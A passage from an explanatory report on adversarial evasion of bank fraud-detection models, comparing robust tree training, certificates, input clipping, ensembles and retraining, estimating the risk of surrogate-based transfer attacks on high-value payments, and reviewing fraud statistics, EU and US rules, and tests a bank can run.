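Chen and colleagues also explain why adding altered rows may work badly for boosted trees. Kantchelian and colleagues had added new examples in each boosting round, but the trees from earlier rounds never trained on them and remained weak points. Yet when Melo and colleagues updated an existing boosted model, it became much more robust, so weak points in earlier trees don't always prevent a large improvement.

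Later methods improved on the original. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes TREANT, which lets users write rules for what the attacker can do but is slow to train. It also describes GROOT, which calculates the worst case more efficiently. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a robust form of boosting.

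Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods on six datasets, including a sample of 10,000 payments from IEEE-CIS. The attacker could change each feature by 0.00015. The table gives the medians on the payment data:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
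| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| Robust forest (Chen and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Robust boosted trees (Chen and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Provably robust boosting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

TREANT did not finish on these data within 48 hours. The GROOT forest trains in under three seconds and withstands the attack without losing accuracy, but these results do not show that it detects fraud. A model that never flags anything would also withstand the attack, because no change could make it miss more frauds. Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class, and they do not report recall.

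They also raised the share of frauds in the sample, using logarithms of the class sizes. If those sizes were counts, about 57% of the sample was genuine, and the models learned something useful. If they were percentages, 78% was genuine, and a model that flagged nothing would match the best result in the table.

The ordinary forest's poor performance is also puzzling. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the budget so that an attack would fool such a forest on about 10% of the rows it classified correctly, but here the attack fooled it on 87%. A bank should therefore measure recall at a fixed rate of false alarms before adopting a robust forest.

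### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's decision on a given row. For logistic regression, the FGSM formula provides one. The fraud with a logit of 1.8 stays flagged at a threshold of 0.5 for any ε below 1.125.

For boosted trees, a simple method adds up the lowest leaf values that the altered row could reach in each tree. Suppose a fraud's leaves in three trees hold 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and the lowest values within reach are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The logit can't fall below 0.3, so the fraud stays flagged at a probability threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. A negative sum wouldn't prove that the fraud could escape detection, because one tree's lowest leaf might require an amount below €450 and another's an amount above €470. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method takes such conflicts into account.

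A certificate covers every attacker who stays within the budget, whether they know the model, use a surrogate or send queries, because no change that small can alter the model's decision. But the certificate applies to one row and one version of the model, so the bank has to repeat the check after retraining. It also doesn't cover larger changes. If the columns run from 0 to 1 and the largest payment is €25,000, the budget in Gerlach and colleagues' test allows the amount to change by less than €4, so a thief who lowers a €480 payment to €380 is far outside it.

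Certificates don't delay payments, because the bank computes them on test data in advance. But the computing time grows steeply with the depth and number of trees. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests, the best robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while boosted trees were usually quicker to verify. Research on formal guarantees for trees continues, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses symbolic methods.

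### Checking and clipping the inputs

Zeng and colleagues also tested clipping, which limits every numerical feature to within three standard deviations of its mean before the model scores the row. Clipping gave no benefit on the loan dataset and lowered PR-AUC on the other three.

Clipping does little against an attack with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, since a feature that moves from 2.0 to 2.1 is still within the limits. It can also hide real signs of fraud. In the fraudulent payment that Fok and colleagues printed, V17 was −7.14 before the attack, about eight standard deviations below the mean. Clipping would raise it to about −2.5, making the payment look more like a genuine one.

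Clipping wouldn't have stopped Fok and colleagues' much larger attack on this fraud either. Clipping would have partly reversed the change in V28, which ended up about seven standard deviations from the mean. But the attack moved the most informative features towards the mean, where clipping doesn't change them.

A bank could instead reject rows that break the data's rules. This stops an attacker who edits the model's inputs directly and ignores those rules, but not a thief who makes a real payment, because the bank computes that payment's features itself and the row is always valid.

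### Combining several models

If an attack works on only one kind of model, a bank could use several kinds together. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion, argues for adding tree models to a group of models trained by gradient descent, because gradients give an attacker little information about trees. But an attacker doesn't need a tree model's gradient if adversarial examples made using a neural network transfer to it, as they did in Djilani and colleagues' tests on loan data.

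In an ensemble that averages scores, like Zeng and colleagues', two fooled models can outweigh a third. Suppose the logistic regression, the neural network and XGBoost all give a fraud a score of 0.9, and an attack lowers the first two scores to 0.1 but doesn't change XGBoost's. The average falls to 0.37, so the bank would miss the fraud at a threshold of 0.5 but catch it at 0.2.

Averaging didn't make the ensemble more robust than its best member. Under Square Attack without rules, the ensemble's PR-AUC was between those of the neural network and XGBoost on all four datasets. The ensemble's high score of 0.794 on the Kaggle/ULB data probably reflects XGBoost's strength there, since XGBoost alone scored 0.774 under Square Attack.

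The very low scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov should be treated with some caution. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they ran CAPGD, which needs gradients, on an ensemble that includes XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble also scored lower against an attacker with control limits (0.030) than against Square Attack without those limits (0.063). Limits can't help an attacker, so the two figures probably come from different attacks.

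A bank can also flag a payment if any of its models flags it, so that the thief has to fool all of them. This helps less when the transfer rate is high. In Fok and colleagues' experiment, adding the random forest would have caught only 2 of the 36 altered frauds that got past the logistic regression. The models' false alarms also add up. If three models each flag a different 0.5% of genuine payments, the bank has to check 1.5% of them.

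Models that disagree more often should share fewer weaknesses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested this on very large sets of decision trees, all nearly as good as the best tree. Rows altered to fool the best tree also fooled trees with similar predictions more often than trees with different ones. A bank could therefore choose models by how much their decisions differ, not just by type.

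### Hiding and retraining the model

Keeping the model secret prevents white-box attacks without adding false alarms. But an attacker who has similar data can still train a surrogate model and use it to design an attack, as Carminati and colleagues showed in tests on bank transfers.

Hiding the gradients is no safer, as the failure of defensive distillation on images showed. *Enhancing the robustness of credit card fraud detection systems against adversarial attacks* (Rathnayake, 2025) tested distillation on card fraud, along with adversarial training, random noise and Neural Cleanse, a method for finding planted backdoors. All four helped somewhat, but none gave complete protection.

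Retraining makes an attacker's knowledge out of date, but perhaps not by much. Yesterday's model can serve as a surrogate for today's, and the two have trained on nearly the same payments. Retraining helps more once the training data includes the evasions with correct labels, but those labels can take weeks to arrive. Melo and colleagues describe frequent retraining as expensive and see robust models as a way to retrain less often.

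### Limiting repeated attempts

Limiting attempts is effective against attacks such as HopSkipJump, which need many queries about one payment. Blocking a card after a few suspicious attempts ends such an attack almost at once, but it can also block legitimate customers who mistype a code or make several purchases in a row.

A limit on attempts per card doesn't stop an adversarial example made on a surrogate model, because the example needs only one attempt. The limit is also weak against an attack such as FRAUD-RLA, which learns from attempts on many cards. A bank would have to notice the pattern across cards to stop that attack.

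### Relying on features the fraudster cannot set

A model is harder to evade if its score depends mostly on features the thief can't change. Zeng and colleagues give this explanation for their network's small losses on IEEE-CIS. This protection works against white-box attackers too, because knowing that a feature matters doesn't help someone who can't alter it.

A card's history helps defend against these attacks only if the model gives it enough weight. In Lunghi and colleagues' simulation, a random forest and a neural network both used the card's history, but the FRAUD-RLA attack evaded the network far more often than it evaded the forest.

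A thief with several stolen cards can also change the history by switching cards. Melo and colleagues found that using a new card number and using an entirely different card were both very effective. Features based on the shop or the device still help in this case, unless the thief can change those too.

Giving less weight to the amount and other features an attacker can control makes the detector worse at catching ordinary fraud, because those features help to identify it. A bank that relies on history instead will miss more frauds that resemble the card's past spending. It may also raise more false alarms for new customers, who have little history to show that a large purchase is normal for them.

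## What transfer implies for the security of high-value payments

A transferred attack causes a loss only if the attacker meets five conditions. They must get data similar to the bank's, train a surrogate model that resembles the bank's detector, and find a change to the fraudulent payment that is valid and still leaves a profit. The change must then fool the detector as well as the surrogate, and the payment must get past the bank's other controls. Most published experiments test only whether a change fools a second model, with the other four conditions assumed.

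### The case for and against each premise

Getting similar data is probably the hardest part, because a surrogate needs thousands of payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Criminals do hold card details in bulk. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the trade body's intelligence unit returned 2.77 million compromised card numbers to issuers in 2025. But card numbers don't include payment histories. The attacker may not need much data, though, since Demontis and colleagues' surrogates did almost as well with a fifth of the training data. One dishonest employee at a payment processor could also copy a large number of rows.

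An attacker who has the data can easily train a model, since the software is free and runs on a laptop. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues consider black-box attacks on financial models feasible through transfer or through imitation learning, in which the attacker trains a model to copy the target's behaviour. But imitation needs many queries, which are hard for a card thief to make. The attacker also has to guess which aggregated features the bank computes, and can't check which surrogate model most resembles the detector.

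A thief can often find a valid change to a payment because they choose the shop, time, device and amount. Carminati and colleagues' attack worked even when limited to real bank transfers. The best counterargument is that the most obvious way to make a payment look innocent is to lower the amount, which also lowers the thief's profit.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Fok and colleagues' 94% result and the collapse of tree models on Djilani and colleagues' loan data show that attacks can transfer on a large scale, but in both cases the surrogate was trained on the target's own training data. When Cartella and colleagues tested altered frauds on a live system, it accepted 13.6% of them.

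A thief may be able to get around the other controls, which include strong customer authentication (SCA). SCA requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reports that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from SCA or trick customers into authenticating. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require SCA.

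Dynamic linking is one reason to doubt that transferable attacks put high-value payments at risk. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) explains that EU law ties the code for a remote payment to the amount and the payee. A thief who has tricked a cardholder into revealing a code therefore can't reuse it for a different amount. British figures also suggest that controls stop much of the attempted fraud. UK Finance's members prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and lost £595 million, so they stopped 69% of the attempted value. That figure includes fraud the detectors caught, so it overstates what the other controls stop alone.

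### A hypothetical calculation

The probabilities below are hypothetical and do not describe any real bank. Each assumes that the conditions above it hold. Their product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0096, or about 1%. The last column shows how this product changes when one probability varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Condition | Assumed probability | Range tried | Overall result |
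|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets similar data | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.9 | 0.1% to 4.3% |
| Surrogate resembles the detector | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| A valid, profitable change exists | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| The change fools the detector | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.1% to 2.2% |
| The payment passes other controls | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.7 | 0.2% to 2.2% |

The result is proportional to each of the five factors, so the most uncertain ones matter most. Access to data comes first, since it could be anywhere from very unlikely, for a street thief, to nearly certain, for an insider. Transfer comes second. Surrogate quality hardly matters because it is high throughout its range.

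The 1% is also an average over attackers with very different chances of success, because each attacker needs to get the data and build the surrogate only once. In the example, 84% of would-be attackers fail at that stage, while the other 16% get 6% of their payments through. If one of them attempts 1,000 payments, about 60 succeed. A bank could therefore see no such losses for years and then many in a short time.

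The calculation ignores the frauds that a detector misses without any attack. If the detector misses 20% of unaltered frauds, a thief with no data and no surrogate gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of payments through, the same share as with the attack. An attacker can do better by altering a payment when a valid change exists and sending it unaltered otherwise. Then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 30% of payments get past the detector and 9% get past everything. The attack therefore adds three percentage points for a thief who has a good surrogate.

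Multiplying is correct only if each probability really does take the earlier conditions into account, and figures from separate experiments usually don't. There are at least three links between them:

- Better data improve the surrogate and the transfer rate together. If the people who get data are mostly insiders with the bank's own records, the chance of fooling the detector might be 0.8 instead of 0.4, which doubles the overall result.
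- Limits on what the thief can change also make the change smaller, and smaller changes transfer less often. Fok and colleagues shifted every feature, so nobody should multiply their 94% by the chance that a valid change exists.
- The detector's score may decide which other controls apply. EU technical standards let a payment firm skip SCA for remote payments that its analysis rates as low-risk, up to €500 for firms with very little fraud. If the firm uses the same model for this, a fraud that fools the detector also avoids authentication. Raising the last probability from 0.3 to 0.9 on that account would triple the result to 2.9%.

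The last of these seems the most dangerous, because the bank creates it. It is also the easiest to remove, since the bank can base the exemption on evidence that the detector's score doesn't use.

### What a large amount changes

Thieves have reason to put more effort into attacking large payments. Suppose the data and the surrogate cost €20,000, and the attack raises the success rate by three percentage points. On payments of €76, the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA in 2024, the thief gains an average of €2.28 more per attempt and needs nearly 8,800 attempts to recover the cost. On payments of €5,000, the thief gains €150 more per attempt and recovers the cost after about 130.

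This ignores that large payments are harder to get through than small ones. If other controls let through 5% of large payments instead of 30%, the attack adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success, or €25 per attempt. The thief then needs 800 attempts, each on a card with €5,000 to spend.

The amount is one of the detector's features, and the thief wants to keep it high. Splitting €5,000 into ten payments of €500 makes each one look more ordinary, but all ten have to pass for the thief to get the full amount, and each raises the card's count of recent purchases.

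A bank can also hold large payments to a stricter standard. If s is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if it passes and F the cost of a false alarm, flagging it is worthwhile when s·L > (1 − s)·F, which gives a threshold of

s > F / (F + L)

If a false alarm costs €25, the best threshold is 25% for a €76 payment and 0.5% for a €5,000 one. In the three-feature logistic regression from the section on gradient attacks, the fraud with a logit of 1.8 would fall below the first threshold at an ε of about 1.8, but below the second only at about 4.4. Lowering the threshold as the amount rises therefore also defends against evasion, although it causes many more false alarms on large payments. It works only if the scores are true probabilities, and scores from a model trained on data balanced with SMOTE aren't unless the bank corrects them.

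The threshold also depends on whose loss the bank counts. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. A bank that counted only its own 15% of the loss on a €5,000 transfer would set the threshold at 3.2% instead of 0.5%.

Most high-value payments are transfers, not card payments. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) puts the average card payment in the euro area at about €39 in the second half of 2025 and notes that people usually make larger payments by credit transfer. Fraudulent transfers are also larger on average than fraudulent card payments. The table's 2025 figures come from central banks, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) and WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026).

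| Area and period | Average fraudulent card payment | Average fraudulent transfer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, 2024 | €76 | €2,155 | EBA and ECB |
| Euro area, second half of 2025 | about €100, including e-money | €1,800 | Cyprus Mail |
| Belgium, 2025 | €129 | €2,392 | WAM |

Card data provides little evidence about the payments where a single missed fraud costs the most. Bank transfers have their own detectors and features, such as the payee's account. Carminati and colleagues' tests are closer to that setting than anything on the Kaggle/ULB data.

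Banks can delay a large transfer and call the customer, so a person can catch fraud the model missed. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for this. The EBA and ECB report that instant transfers grew from just under 10% of ordinary transfer volumes to almost 16% between 2022 and 2024. The number of instant transfers rose by 98% over that period, and the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%.

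### Cheaper ways to commit the same fraud

Thieves have easier ways to get a payment accepted than training a surrogate. UK Finance counted 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, 13% more than the year before. It says criminals trick cardholders into revealing one-time passcodes, then use them to make a single purchase or register the card in a digital wallet. A convincing phone call can get a thief past authentication without any knowledge of the detector. The average loss per case is small, however, and fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

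Card testing, or an enumeration attack, doesn't require a victim on the phone, because software tries many combinations of card details to find ones that work. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says the company blocked 13% more of these attacks in six months, while losses from them fell by 16% year on year. These figures are Visa's account of its own defences.

In the EEA, stolen card details accounted for more than 56% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, and manipulation of the payer for about 9%. This seems to contradict the British emphasis on deception, though the two may classify fraud differently. The European category of payer manipulation covers cases where a fraudster persuades the payer to make the payment. If a thief tricks the payer into revealing a passcode and then makes the payment, it probably counts as theft of card details.

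The EBA and ECB also suggest that fraudsters may keep card payments small to avoid detection or strong customer authentication (SCA). Fraudsters can evade detection this way without any mathematics, by guessing that small payments attract less attention.

The easy way to steal larger sums is to persuade customers to send the money themselves. British victims lost £576 million this way in 2025, about £2,300 per case, compared with £158 per case of card fraud. The payment comes from the customer's own device with genuine authentication, so the fraudster has very little to disguise. Visa also concludes that checks at authorisation alone can't stop scams when the customer behaves legitimately.

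Visa's report includes no gradient-based or surrogate-based attack on a live card-fraud model, and neither does the list of techniques in The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, which summarizes the European Payments Council's review of threats. Cartella and colleagues attacked a live system, but as a research test, and it may not have involved cards. These sources therefore provide no documented criminal case to support the argument from transfer.

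This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The official categories record how the thief obtained the card or deceived the payer, not how they chose the amount or the shop. If someone used a surrogate to disguise a payment with a stolen card number, the bank would report it as ordinary theft of card details, and might not know that a surrogate was used. The figures do show that criminals already make plenty of money without such attacks, so they have little reason to pay for one while the cheaper methods work.

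### Baviskar's attempt to put the damage in money

The usual measures of robustness don't show what an attack would cost a bank. Baviskar (December 2025) tried to fill this gap in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, which combines attacks with measures of financial loss and evidence for risk managers. The abstract mentions fraud detection, but all the reported results are for credit default. The attacker knows everything about the model, a small neural network, and the study doesn't test transfer.

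With ε = 0.05 on standardised columns, PGD lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and FGSM lowered it by almost the same amount. At ε = 0.1, PGD lowered the AUC to about 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores. These results are plausible for a neural network on loan data and agree with the other studies of such models.

The main financial result, a 5% rise in expected loss, is much less convincing. Expected loss here is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan the lender would lose and the size of the loan. The probability appears to be the model's own score. If so, the measure shows the loss predicted from the model's scores after the attack rather than the lender's actual loss.

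For fraud, the expected loss can fall while the actual loss rises. Suppose an attack lowers the score of a €5,000 fraud from 0.9 to 0.1. The expected loss falls from €4,500 to €500, but the fraud now passes and the bank loses €5,000. Baviskar's figure probably rose because the attack altered every row and raised the scores of the many borrowers who would have repaid.

The study's formula for the best decision threshold also appears to have the wrong numerator. It divides the cost of a missed case by the sum of the two costs, whereas the derivation above divides the cost of a false alarm by that sum. For a €5,000 payment and a €25 false alarm, a bank using the study's formula would flag only payments with a score above 99.5%. The software instead searches directly for the threshold with the lowest cost, so the error may not have affected the results.

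Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's effect on AUC, although Baviskar writes that it recovered a substantial part of what was lost to the attack. AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack, so the attack still lowered it by about 0.077. Calibration, the match between scores and actual default rates, did improve a lot, with the average error under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03.

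The study reports no attack budget at which a model's SHAP explanations had changed but its AUC had not, so it does not support the further claim that explanations change before accuracy does and could give a bank early warning. At an ε of 0.01, the smallest attack reported, the AUC had already fallen to 0.712.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), a companion paper from a few days later, claims that attacks do nearly twice as much damage to models in turbulent markets as in calm ones. It states explicitly that its expected loss uses the model's predictions. Before the attack, its models separated good loans from bad ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0000 on Lending Club data, while *FraudBench*'s neural network had a PR-AUC of 0.308 on loans from the same lender. A perfect score usually means that the inputs include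 something recorded after the outcome, such as the total repaid. By the paper's own monetary measure, the attack did slightly more damage in calm markets than in turbulent ones.

Neither paper gives a bank a usable estimate of what evasion would cost, though measuring robustness in money is the right aim. The loss from an attack is the value of the frauds that get past the detector, minus the value of those that would have passed without the attack.

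### What the rules require

EU law treats the two uses in Baviskar's study, credit scoring and card-fraud detection, differently. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including attacks that use adversarial examples. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but the same entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

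The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, covers the detector as part of the bank's computer systems. Banks must manage these systems' risks, test them, report major incidents and supervise outside suppliers, which would include the vendor of a fraud model. Selected institutions must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years, in which testers imitate known attackers on live systems. The act doesn't specifically require tests with adversarial examples. Because the penetration tests are based on intelligence about real criminals, testers may well leave out an attack with no documented criminal use.

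In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked US banks to have independent staff challenge each model, check its design, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes. It also called for tests across a wide range of inputs, including extreme values. An evasion test fits that description, but the guidance predates FGSM and doesn't specify one. Baviskar cites SR 11-7 as support for monitoring the stability of explanations, although SHAP appeared only in 2017.

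NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The 2025 edition covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and classifies attackers by what they know. A bank and its auditors can use it as a shared vocabulary for describing a test. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no minimum robustness for detectors.

A bank can therefore comply with all four texts without knowing how its detector performs against a transferred attack.

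### What a bank should measure

Each premise of the argument suggests something that a bank can test on a copy of its own system:

1. Measure recall by value as well as by number. If a bank faces 98 frauds of €76 and two of €5,000, and misses only the two large ones, its recall is 98%, but it loses 57% of the money at risk.
2. Train surrogates on what an outsider could plausibly have, such as public data, an old extract or a small leaked sample, and then on the bank's own data. The difference shows how much the bank depends on keeping its data secret.
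3. Attack with real, profitable payments instead of edited rows, and compare the results with those for the same frauds unaltered and with random valid changes.
4. Run the altered payments through the whole chain of rules, SCA exemptions and review, and count those that pass everything. This replaces the multiplication of separate probabilities and captures the links between them.
5. Repeat the test at the thresholds the bank would really use for large payments, and record the false alarms.
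6. Make sure that the random sample of payments sent to review includes enough large ones that the detector passed.

The number of large frauds limits how much such a test can prove. If none of 30 altered frauds passes, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the bank needs about 300 altered frauds with no successes. Few banks will have that many recent card frauds of €5,000, so most would have to pool several years of cases or share them with other banks. Until then, banks have to protect the largest payments with limits, authentication and delays, whatever the detector's score.
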